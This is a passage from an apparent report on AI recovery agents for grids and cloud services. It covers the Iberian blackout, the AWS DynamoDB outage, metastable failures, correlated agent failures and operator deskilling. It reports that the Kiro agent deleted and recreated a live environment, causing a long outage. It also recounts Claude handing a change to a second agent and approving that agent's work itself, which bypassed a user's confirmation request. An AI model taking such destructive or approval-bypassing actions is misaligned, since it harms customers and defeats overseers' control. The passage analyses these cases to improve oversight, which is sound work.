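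The blackout disrupted telecommunications across much of the peninsula, which might well have cut off an AI recovery agent in a distant data centre, as one would expect from the Carnegie paper's argument. The engineers who restored power were the fallback, and they also had trouble reaching one another.

### From frequent small faults to rare large ones

Some of the faults in a storm are ordinary ones, such as a tree falling on a line. A scheme that isolates such faults every week has shown that its switches, radios and batteries work, so its everyday record is useful evidence of how it will perform in a storm. The results from EPRI and the Department of Energy are consistent with this. The record stops being useful evidence when the storm removes something the scheme relies on. For example, the neighbouring feeder may also be down, or may already be carrying another district's load. Engineers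 know to look for these conditions, so they can test for them.

The Iberian collapse was a system-wide failure rather than many feeder faults at once, and no number of successful feeder restorations would have made it less likely or easier to stop. A success rate that pools both kinds of event barely reflects failures in such collapses. If a utility has 400 small faults a year and one system-wide collapse every 25 years, automation that fails in every collapse adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average failure rate.

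The harm is distributed quite differently. If each person in Spain and Portugal went without power for only five hours on average, the blackout caused about 15 billion person-minutes of outage, roughly 800 times the outage time the five American utilities avoided in a year. (Most of the utilities' customers are households rather than individuals, so a fair ratio might be 300 or 400.) An operator should therefore make a separate reliability claim for each kind of event and state which kinds have no record.

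Small events can still warn of large ones if someone studies their causes as well as counting them. A solar plant that trips too early on an ordinary afternoon does almost no harm, but it reveals the same wrong setting that helped cause the blackout in Spain. For this reason, the panel recommended that operators investigate every unexpected trip. The cascade was unprecedented, but the panel found that its root causes resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. A later ENTSO-E inquiry, reported by Balkan Green Energy News, attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage. The slides *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) state that the rise in voltage was not unexpected.

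How far this applies to AI depends on what the AI learns from. In grid records, shedding load was nearly always the right response to falling frequency, so a model trained on them could easily learn the same rule that the Iberian relays followed, which leaves out voltage. Engineers would find that omission harder to spot in a model than in a relay, whose settings they can read. A model that reasons from physics might do better, and it could consider voltage, frequency and reactor status together. A language model would still be far too slow for the last five seconds.

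An AI assistant could more plausibly have helped in the half hour before, from 12:03 to 12:32. Operators then had time to consider switching back on the reactors they had turned off, and an assistant might have helped by raising the question. Engineers could test this by giving an agent the recorded measurements up to 12:32, with names and places disguised, and checking what it advised.

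## Cloud outages in which recovery automation spread the failure

Automatic recovery worsened an outage of about fourteen and a half hours at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. Engineers repaired the original fault after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage continued for about 12 more hours. After the repair, automatic systems were slow to catch up and in places took working equipment out of service.

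AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the failure in unusual detail. It describes conventional automation and does not mention a learned model. Times below are in Pacific time.

### How redundant programs deleted a live plan

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to keep track of their own work. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a service's name into the network addresses of machines that can answer. Those machines change constantly as AWS adds capacity and hardware breaks. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, far too many to update by hand.

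AWS had split the job between two kinds of program. A *Planner* monitored the machines and regularly wrote a new plan for how to share traffic among them. An *Enactor* applied the plan to the directory. AWS ran three Enactors in separate groups of data centres, so that updates would continue if one of them failed. They worked independently, but all three wrote to the same directory. The failure went as follows:

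1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in force. It made this check only once, before it started work.
2. Unusual delays then held it up, and it had to retry several of its updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans, applied it quickly everywhere, and began a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date, so nothing stopped it.
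5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one. At 11:48 pm, DynamoDB's name stopped leading to any address at all.

The loss of the active plan left the directory system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan. All three Enactors were still running, but none could repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

This error was a race condition, which occurs only when two programs' steps happen in an unlucky order. The spare Enactors protected AWS against a crash, but they also made this failure possible, because it required at least two Enactors. Redundancy may still have been the right choice, since a single Enactor might well have failed more often. But a reliability calculation that multiplied three independent failure probabilities would have missed this failure.

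### Four failures that people had to end

Engineers traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am, but by then other services had developed separate problems.

| Failure | Began | What ended it | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty DNS record | 11:48 pm | Engineers restored the record | 2:25 am |
| Collapse of server leases | 2:25 am | Engineers limited new work and restarted selected machines | 5:28 am |
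| Backlog of network updates | 5:28 am | Engineers reduced the load | 10:36 am |
| Flapping health checks | 5:30 am | Engineers switched off automatic failover | 9:36 am |

In EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, a management program holds a lease on each physical server and must check in with the server every few minutes to keep the lease. The check depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to run out as soon as DynamoDB became unreachable. Virtual machines that were already running continued normally, but a server without a lease could not accept new ones.

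When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting selected machines to empty their queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later.

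New virtual machines could now start, but each one needed network settings before it could communicate. The system that distributes those settings had hours of delayed updates to work through, and by 6:21 am it was falling behind. As a result, some new machines had no working connection.

This delay then caused automated health checks to remove working machines from service. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, rely on a separate system that tests each machine and removes any that fail. This system had put new machines into service before their network settings arrived. Their checks alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing healthy machines from the directory and restoring them. The extra work slowed the system down, and the late results triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at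 6:52 am. Engineers disabled the failover 2 hours and 44 minutes later, which brought all the healthy machines back into service, and re-enabled it at 2:09 pm.

Other repair programs began jobs they could not finish. After failed health checks, automation shut down machines belonging to Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, while EC2 could not reliably supply replacements. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. With no replacements available, some customers' Redshift systems got stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the outage officially ended.

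Afterwards, AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, throttling based on queue length, and new tests of lease recovery. Its existing scale tests had evidently not covered a mass loss of leases. AWS apparently had a way to run DynamoDB for a while without the automation, but it does not explain what replaced the Enactors or how well that worked.

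The case also gives a reason for faster automation. Leases expired gradually over more than two and a half hours. If engineers had restored the DNS record in 20 minutes, fewer leases would have lapsed and the management program might have handled them. This is a guess, because AWS has not published how many had expired at each point. But engineers took 50 minutes to identify the cause, and an AI assistant that sped up the diagnosis could have shortened the outage by much more than 50 minutes.

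### Why the overload outlasted its cause

The lease collapse was a metastable failure, because the overload continued after the missing DNS record that triggered it was restored. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the general framework. It describes such failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict, because nothing in a system's past indicates that they will happen.

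*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how retries can keep a service down. A server can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program briefly cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, the senders try again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests a second are now arriving, so requests keep timing out and the senders keep retrying.

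Write C for capacity, L for the rate of new requests and a for the number of times each request is sent during an overload. The service can stay stuck if

aL > C

Here a is 2, so engineers have to bring new requests below 500 a second before the server can catch up. They must turn away more than 200 of every 700 customers for a while, even though the server could handle all 700 if nobody were retrying. Once the queue has cleared, the retries stop and everyone can return.

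The same inequality implies that this server always recovers from a brief disturbance when it receives fewer than 500 requests a second. Between 500 and 1,000, it normally works well but can become stuck after a disturbance. Bronson and colleagues call this condition *vulnerable*. Operators choose to run in this range because it is efficient. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of the traffic, so the two together can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

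A long queue can also keep a server from recovering after a surge in load. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, most of them at AWS, simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Senders wait five seconds before retrying, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it remained stuck for the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation.

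The likely reason is how long requests wait. A request at the back of a full queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, so its sender has given up by the time the server answers. The server works at full speed, but almost all of its work is useless. In a queue of 35, the wait is about 3.5 seconds, which is within the time limit, so the backlog shrinks. The longer queue rejects fewer requests in a small surge, which makes it look safer. The lease renewals failed in much the same way, because they took so long that they expired before finishing.

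Retry storms like this are a common source of outages in services that handle health checks and configuration updates, according to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025). Recovery automation depends on both.

Retries are only one way that recovery automation can spread a failure. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to components that each act to restore stability but disrupt one another. Its main case is a real incident at a large gaming company. A cluster manager, a conventional program that keeps enough servers running, monitored regular signals from each active server. If a signal was late, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were too busy to send their signals on time, so the manager put them to sleep. Servers went to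 sleep immediately but took much longer to wake. By the time the replacements were ready, the old servers were asleep, so the replacements were overloaded too. The number of active servers rose and fell indefinitely, even after the crashed servers had recovered.

The manager's repairs kept the cluster broken. Farahbakhsh and colleagues changed only the timing, so that the manager delays each sleep command for longer than a server takes to wake plus the time it waits for a signal. They proved that, with this change, a model of the cluster always recovers if the crashes eventually stop and having enough active servers ends the overload.

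AWS's flapping health checks resemble this case but were not clearly metastable. The backlog of network settings that triggered them lasted until 10:36 am, an hour after engineers disabled the failover, so nobody can tell whether the flapping would have stopped once the backlog cleared.

Engineers can search for the conditions that cause these failures before an outage. Isaacs and colleagues start with a mathematical model that runs in seconds, check its predictions in a simulator, and then try the most dangerous settings on more realistic software. In their example, the model put the tipping point at around 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 more waiting to retry. The more realistic software reproduced the collapse, but with a 20% higher share of retries than the simulator had predicted. They regard a stress test on the real service as by far the most credible evidence. The evidence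 so far on AI recovery agents is discouraging, since none of those Clark and colleagues tested fully diagnosed a metastable failure.

### The Kiro incident

The closest documented case of an AI agent causing an outage while fixing a problem also comes from AWS. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool that can act by itself, change a live system that customers use to examine their AWS spending. This happened in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

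The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said that in both cases "the engineers let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention". Employees said that the tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that nobody had asked a second person to approve the changes, as is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described a brief interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that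 the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon said the engineer's permissions were too broad, which is compatible with the employees' account that nobody required a second approval. Its statement did not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If both accounts are right, the outage required both the agent's choice and the access to carry it out. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but that does not show that the agent's choice was sound. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might have looked for a smaller repair first, and an agent with poor judgement will attempt destructive actions more often. Amazon had told the newspaper that the second event did not affect a "customer facing AWS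 service", which could be consistent with the later denial, but outsiders can't check this.

Another dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference disappeared before a staff meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, that a user error caused it, and that Amazon's systems failed to contain the effects. This case is weaker evidence about recovery because it concerns changes people made with AI help, not an agent repairing a fault.

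### Old information and simultaneous repairs

The Kiro case shows that an AI agent with broad permissions can take a service down while trying to fix it, but not that AI agents have caused cascades or metastable failures. The evidence for those failures comes from conventional automation, and extending it to AI agents requires a separate argument for each mechanism.

The problem of acting on old information probably carries over most easily to AI agents. The slow Enactor failed because conditions changed between its check and its action, and a language model can take minutes to reason about a problem. Suppose that in a storm, changes that affect a switching plan occur at random, once every 20 minutes on average. A program that acts 30 seconds after reading the grid's state has about a 2% chance of acting on old information. For an agent that takes ten minutes, the chance is 1 − e^(−10/20),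 or about 39%. Engineers can make the agent check again immediately before each command, which the Enactor did not do.

Simultaneous action is also well documented in ordinary software. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident in which an air conditioner failed and a server overheated. A temperature controller put the server to sleep, but a load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. Each program followed its own rule without any information about the other.

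In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro imagines the same pattern with AI. One agent adds capacity to a slow database, another removes the capacity to save money, and a third redirects traffic to it, and the database is down within two minutes. Vaccaro manages monitoring products, his scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has documented such an outage. A similar conflict could arise on a power grid. If feeder B has 5 megawatts to spare and agents on two neighbouring feeders each plan to move 4 megawatts onto it, each plan is safe alone, but together they would overload the feeder. Fixed rules can conflict in the same way, but engineers can list every pair of rules in advance. With learned models they would have to rely on testing the agents together, and most current tests involve a single agent.

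In several of these cases, the automation removed something before its replacement was ready. The cluster manager put busy servers to sleep, the health checks led to the shutdown of Lambda's machines, and Kiro deleted an environment that it planned to rebuild. Replacing something usually takes longer than removing it and requires more things to work. An agent that restores power has the same problem whenever its plan opens a switch on a live line before closing another.

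### Copies of one model fail together

Having a second AI agent check the first one's work helps only if the two make different mistakes, and there is now direct evidence that copies of one model mostly don't. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and a program scored both against fixed rules. When both agents ran on the same small model from Mistral, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent.

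Part of the two agents' tendency to fail together could come from the handover, since a bad first step makes the second step harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues separated this effect from that of sharing a model by changing only the model behind the second agent. Using a different model significantly reduced the tendency to fail together, but choosing one from another company gave no significant further reduction. This counts against the common assumption that buying from two vendors guarantees diversity.

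The size of the effect may not carry over to stronger agents. The agents tested failed on more than a third of tasks, and nobody has measured how often much more reliable agents fail together. If the same proportion held for two agents that each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01, they would fail together on about 0.9% of demands, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

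Adding a third agent and taking a majority vote has limits of its own. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses three agents whose answers go to a voter, the component that combines them. If Φ is the chance that at least two agents fail and θ is the chance that the voter fails, then the chance that the whole arrangement fails is about

θ + (1 − θ)Φ

Adding more agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below θ. Suppose a system has three agents, each of which fails on 5% of demands, and a voter that fails on 0.1%. If the agents fail independently, the system fails on about 0.8% of demands. If a shared cause makes all three fail on 4% of demands, and only the rest of their failures are independent, the system fails on about 4.1%, which is barely better than the 5% for a single agent. Agents on different models can still have a shared cause of failure, because they usually have the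 same prompt, the same evidence and overlapping training data.

Sending disagreements between agents to a person doesn't catch mistakes that the agents share. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and others of three conventional machine-learning components, in which 57% of errors occurred when the components agreed. Pan and colleagues say that an extra agent adds little unless it brings new information. For a grid, the first agent might work from the control room's data and the checking agent from customers' meter readings.

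Using different models can still be worthwhile, because one may solve tasks that another never does, as in Fu and colleagues' tests. The larger fear, that many utilities could lose their recovery agents at the same moment because they share a model, remains extrapolation. Thapa and colleagues describe how a faulty update or a compromised supplier could cause this, but their argument is conceptual and no such event is on record.

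### When the repairer needs what has failed

A repair system has a circular dependence when it needs the service it is supposed to repair. AWS had tried to avoid this by giving the Enactors as few dependencies as possible, so that they could work in any emergency, but other tools had more dependencies. By 1:15 am, engineers had repaired internal tools that they needed for the rest of the recovery. Some customers could not sign in to the AWS control panel for more than an hour and a half.

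An earlier outage, on 7 December 2021, followed a similar pattern. AWS (2021) explains that it ran its monitoring, internal DNS and authorisation services on one internal network. Huang and colleagues list internal DNS and authorisation among the services that the outage disrupted. A recovery agent would use these two services to find other machines and prove that it has permission to change them.

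AI services can also depend on the cloud. The Financial Times lists ChatGPT among the services that the October outage took offline. A utility whose recovery agent ran on an affected service would have lost the agent too. Average availability hides this problem, because a service that is down for fourteen and a half hours is still available for 99.8% of the year. An agent that goes down with the service cannot repair that outage. A reliability claim for a recovery agent should therefore use its availability during the outages it is meant to fix.

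Whether an AI agent can keep working during a cloud outage depends partly on how it is hosted. Virtual machines that were already running in Northern Virginia stayed up, so an agent on one of them could have kept working if it didn't need DynamoDB or a new machine. A smaller model on a utility's own computers, with backup power and local copies of the network maps, would avoid most of the dependence on the cloud, but would probably be less capable.

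An AI agent could also, in theory, cause failures in the infrastructure it runs on. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) argues that an agent's poor choices can spread failures down to the underlying hardware and power. In an extreme case, an agent could mistakenly cut power to its own data centre. The Carnegie paper's concern about mutual dependence between AI and infrastructure includes this possibility, but no public case shows an AI agent disabling itself in this way.

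A fallback can also fail to start because the main system gives wrong answers instead of none. AWS's support centre moved to another region during the outage, as planned. It was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. The account-checking system instead returned invalid answers, so the bypass never started, and customers could not open or view support cases for almost three hours. AI agents usually fail by giving a plausible wrong answer, so a fallback that starts only when the agent stops responding would miss most of their failures.

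### Causes without rates

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure can happen. Incident reports can't show how often it happens, because they leave out the times when the same system worked.

AWS does not publish how many plans the Enactors had applied before October 2025, so its report is equally consistent with very different failure rates. If each of the three Enactors had applied one plan a minute for five years, they would have completed about 7.9 million updates, and one outage would be a rate of about 1 in 8 million. If each had applied one plan an hour, the rate would be about 1 in 130,000.

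Published reports are also a selected sample. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an outage has broad and significant effects on customers. That excludes successful recoveries and small failures such as the Kiro incident, which became public through a newspaper. Isaacs and colleagues write that resilience mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. This is plausible, and AWS's researchers are in a position to know, but readers cannot confirm it from the public reports.

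Huang and colleagues read hundreds of outage reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one at Twitter that they studied from inside the company. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and in over 55% of cases engineers recovered by directly reducing the load. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. These figures cover only severe, publicly reported outages, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a particular service is to have a metastable failure. The researchers also often had to use their own judgement because the reports lacked detail.

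Pan and colleagues' data on self-driving test cars show how misleading incident counts can be without the distance driven. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 0.083 times per thousand miles, and Zoox's did so 0.593 times, about seven times as often. Yet a list of incidents would make Waymo look nearly four times worse, because its cars drove much further and dropped out 224 times in total, compared with 58 for Zoox. Pan and colleagues therefore use written accounts of AI incidents only to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

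Even the number of failures caused by AI is open to dispute, because the company that decides whether AI was a cause has an interest in the answer. Amazon called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved in the two outages and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Amazon may be right, since the Financial Times reported that it had a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. At that level of use, AI would be involved in many incidents even if it caused none of them. To settle the question, Amazon would have to publish the number of incidents per thousand changes, with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty. It presumably has most of the data. A utility could collect the same figures from the day it introduces a recovery agent by logging each time the agent acted or should have acted, the version in use, and the result.

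## Experiments on operators who rely on automation

People ended most of the large failures described so far, including the AWS outage and the blackout in Spain and Portugal. An operator that depends on an AI recovery agent needs to know whether its staff could still end such a failure after years of watching the agent work. Psychologists have studied this question since long before AI was considered for recovery work, so most of their experiments concern conventional automation.

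### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they can't work out how to automate. That gives operators the hardest cases without the easy ones they used to practise on. They also need more skill than usual when they have to take over, because something is probably wrong with the plant.

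Control skills fade without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the expert may control the plant like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. A person who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture.

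The first people to supervise an automated plant usually learned to run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. If a utility's engineers can manage without the AI agent in its second year of use, that is only weak evidence that its engineers could do so in the twentieth.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

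Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and did not test the argument as a whole. A capable AI agent might also weaken one of the argument's premises by handling unfamiliar faults, which would leave people fewer hard cases. But the remaining cases would be rarer and harder, and staff would have to handle even easy faults whenever the agent lost its data link.

### Failures that people miss

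*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that reliance on automation makes people miss its failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

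After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine was constant. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

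Control room operators have many competing tasks during a storm, such as directing crews and answering calls. Having one person only watch the AI agent might therefore help, but probably less than the experiment suggests. Its sessions lasted half an hour, which is about as long as people can watch for rare events, according to the older studies that Bainbridge cites. The failures also had to be frequent enough to measure in that time, whereas if an AI agent fails four times a year, each of five shift teams will see less than one failure a year on average.

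### Better routine work and worse breakdowns

The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that more automation helps operators while it works and hurts them when it stops. It is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that tested this hypothesis. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, meaning how much of the job the automation does, and each experiment compared at least two degrees. In its results, a correlation of 1 would mean that the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

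| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. Automation that also chose what to do was correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90), although the second figure seems to rest on only two experiments. If the pattern holds for AI, engineers would be better able to take over from an agent that diagnoses a fault and leaves the switching plan to them than from one that supplies the plan.

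These correlations show how consistently performance changed but not by how much, so a utility cannot use them to predict how many minutes a manual restoration would take. Most participants were also students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effect in licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures with conventional automation in a full nuclear control room simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, and their performance after a failure did not get worse.

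Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures never did. Awareness was measured by asking which readings mattered, not what those readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings pointed towards the lumberjack effect.

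The objection about the valve is the most important one for AI recovery. The nuclear study suggests that a dependable assistant does not stop experts from handling a broken plant, but an operator also needs to know what happens when the assistant is wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning have also questioned whether anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a complex system. If they are right, a utility has to test its own crews.

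### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

More direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during an examination. They then switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still worked without it on some days.

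The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before and three months after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

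The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to their normal level. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

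The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Randomised trials elsewhere had found that AI adds about 8 percentage points, so the same doctors with similar patients should have reached about 36%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, the AI helped less than usual, or the doctors had become less attentive even when it was on. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers later described it as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

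Even if the decline is real, lack of practice doesn't explain it well, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skill of such experienced doctors was unlikely to change much in a few months. They suggest that people who come to rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and attention may change faster than skill. If so, switching the agent off now and then might not keep a utility's engineers sharp. But a doctor may perform several colonoscopies a day, whereas a regional operator sees 12 major events a year, so loss of practice is probably a bigger danger on the grid than it was in these clinics.

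### AI advice during software incidents

The evidence from software teams is closer to the subject but much weaker. *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a conference talk by Reed published in May 2026, collects stories from people who respond to software failures. In one, a team had to repair a service written in Go, a programming language its members barely knew, so they asked an AI to translate working code from Java. The AI's code caused a second incident. Reed, who coordinates incident response at the company Chime, guesses that this made the whole incident two to three times as long, but says nobody can prove it.

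This team had never had the skill, so it did not lose it through using AI. The AI let the team go ahead without it. Reed thinks a coordinator who had known about the AI would have found somebody who knew Go. A utility could face the same problem if its AI agent proposed a switching plan for a substation that nobody on shift understood.

Reed also describes an experiment with nurses. They performed 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. The nurses were free to overrule the AI, but evidently did not do so often enough to cancel out its errors.

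### Why approval is not an independent check

In theory, human approval can prevent most of an AI recovery agent's wrong plans from being carried out. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it for service restoration, and the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong plan for 1% of faults, and an engineer who approves each plan misses 5% of the wrong ones. A utility with 400 faults a year would carry out a wrong plan about once every five years, rather than four times a year.

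The 5% miss rate might come from a test in which engineers had plenty of time and all the original data. During a storm, they may have neither. If they miss 80% of wrong plans under those conditions, a utility with the same agent and faults would carry out about three wrong plans a year, 16 times as many as at 5%. Both miss rates are invented for illustration, but a safety case that includes human approval needs a measured one.

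If a storm requires 30 switching plans an hour, one engineer has two minutes to review each, compared with the 15 to 30 minutes that the operators Bainbridge described took to understand the state of their plant. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a continuous stream of AI alerts can overload operators, and that people under stress attend to fewer things and tolerate less complexity. An engineer can either approve plans more quickly or let them queue, which leaves customers without power for longer.

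More time would not help much if the engineer sees only the AI's account of the fault. Suppose a sensor has failed, and the AI concludes that the fault is in the wrong section. It then selects the alarms that fit this diagnosis and writes a clear explanation. The plan follows from the explanation, so checking one against the other would not reveal the error. The engineer would need a separate source, such as a crew's report or the raw readings from neighbouring switches.

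Thorough checking also uses up the time that automation was meant to save. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. An engineer who works out each plan independently provides a strong check but restores power at roughly manual speed.

Software can also bypass human approval. In another of Reed's stories, a user told the AI agent Claude to ask for confirmation before changing a phrase in some code. Claude passed the job to a second agent, then approved that agent's work itself and told it to save the change. A control room can prevent this with a separate program that holds each command until it receives a code that only a person can issue.

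Engineers can make approval more independent by recording their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. They could also ask the agent for evidence without a recommendation. According to Reed, the nurses did better with only an explanation from the AI than with a recommendation, and the difference grew as the AI's errors grew. This agrees with the meta-analysis, in which the harm was greatest once automation chose the action.

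A utility can measure how well approval works by planting wrong plans among correct ones. If engineers catch 59 planted errors in a row, then by the zero-failure rule there is 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake because operators would stop trusting it. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments, however, people caught more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied. Planting the errors in a simulator avoids most of this conflict, provided the simulated session is as busy as a real storm.

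### Practice, staffing and displays

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge preferred to let them run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that was impractical, they would need a simulator. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but only a realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training to cover general strategies for solving problems, not only set responses. She also pointed out that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

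Bainbridge cites studies in which process operators learned to diagnose some faults from simple pictures of a control panel, but needed a moving simulation to learn to diagnose faults that develop over time. These studies show that training can teach fault-finding, but not how often a trained person must practise to keep the skill, which a utility needs to know before it schedules drills.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is acceptable, because people can give more attention to the rest of a job when a tool reliably takes over part of it. They consider the loss unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills that staff need when the tool is missing or misleading. They recommend scheduled work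 with the AI off, separate audits of performance with and without it, and displays that show its uncertainty. The letter reports no test of these measures.

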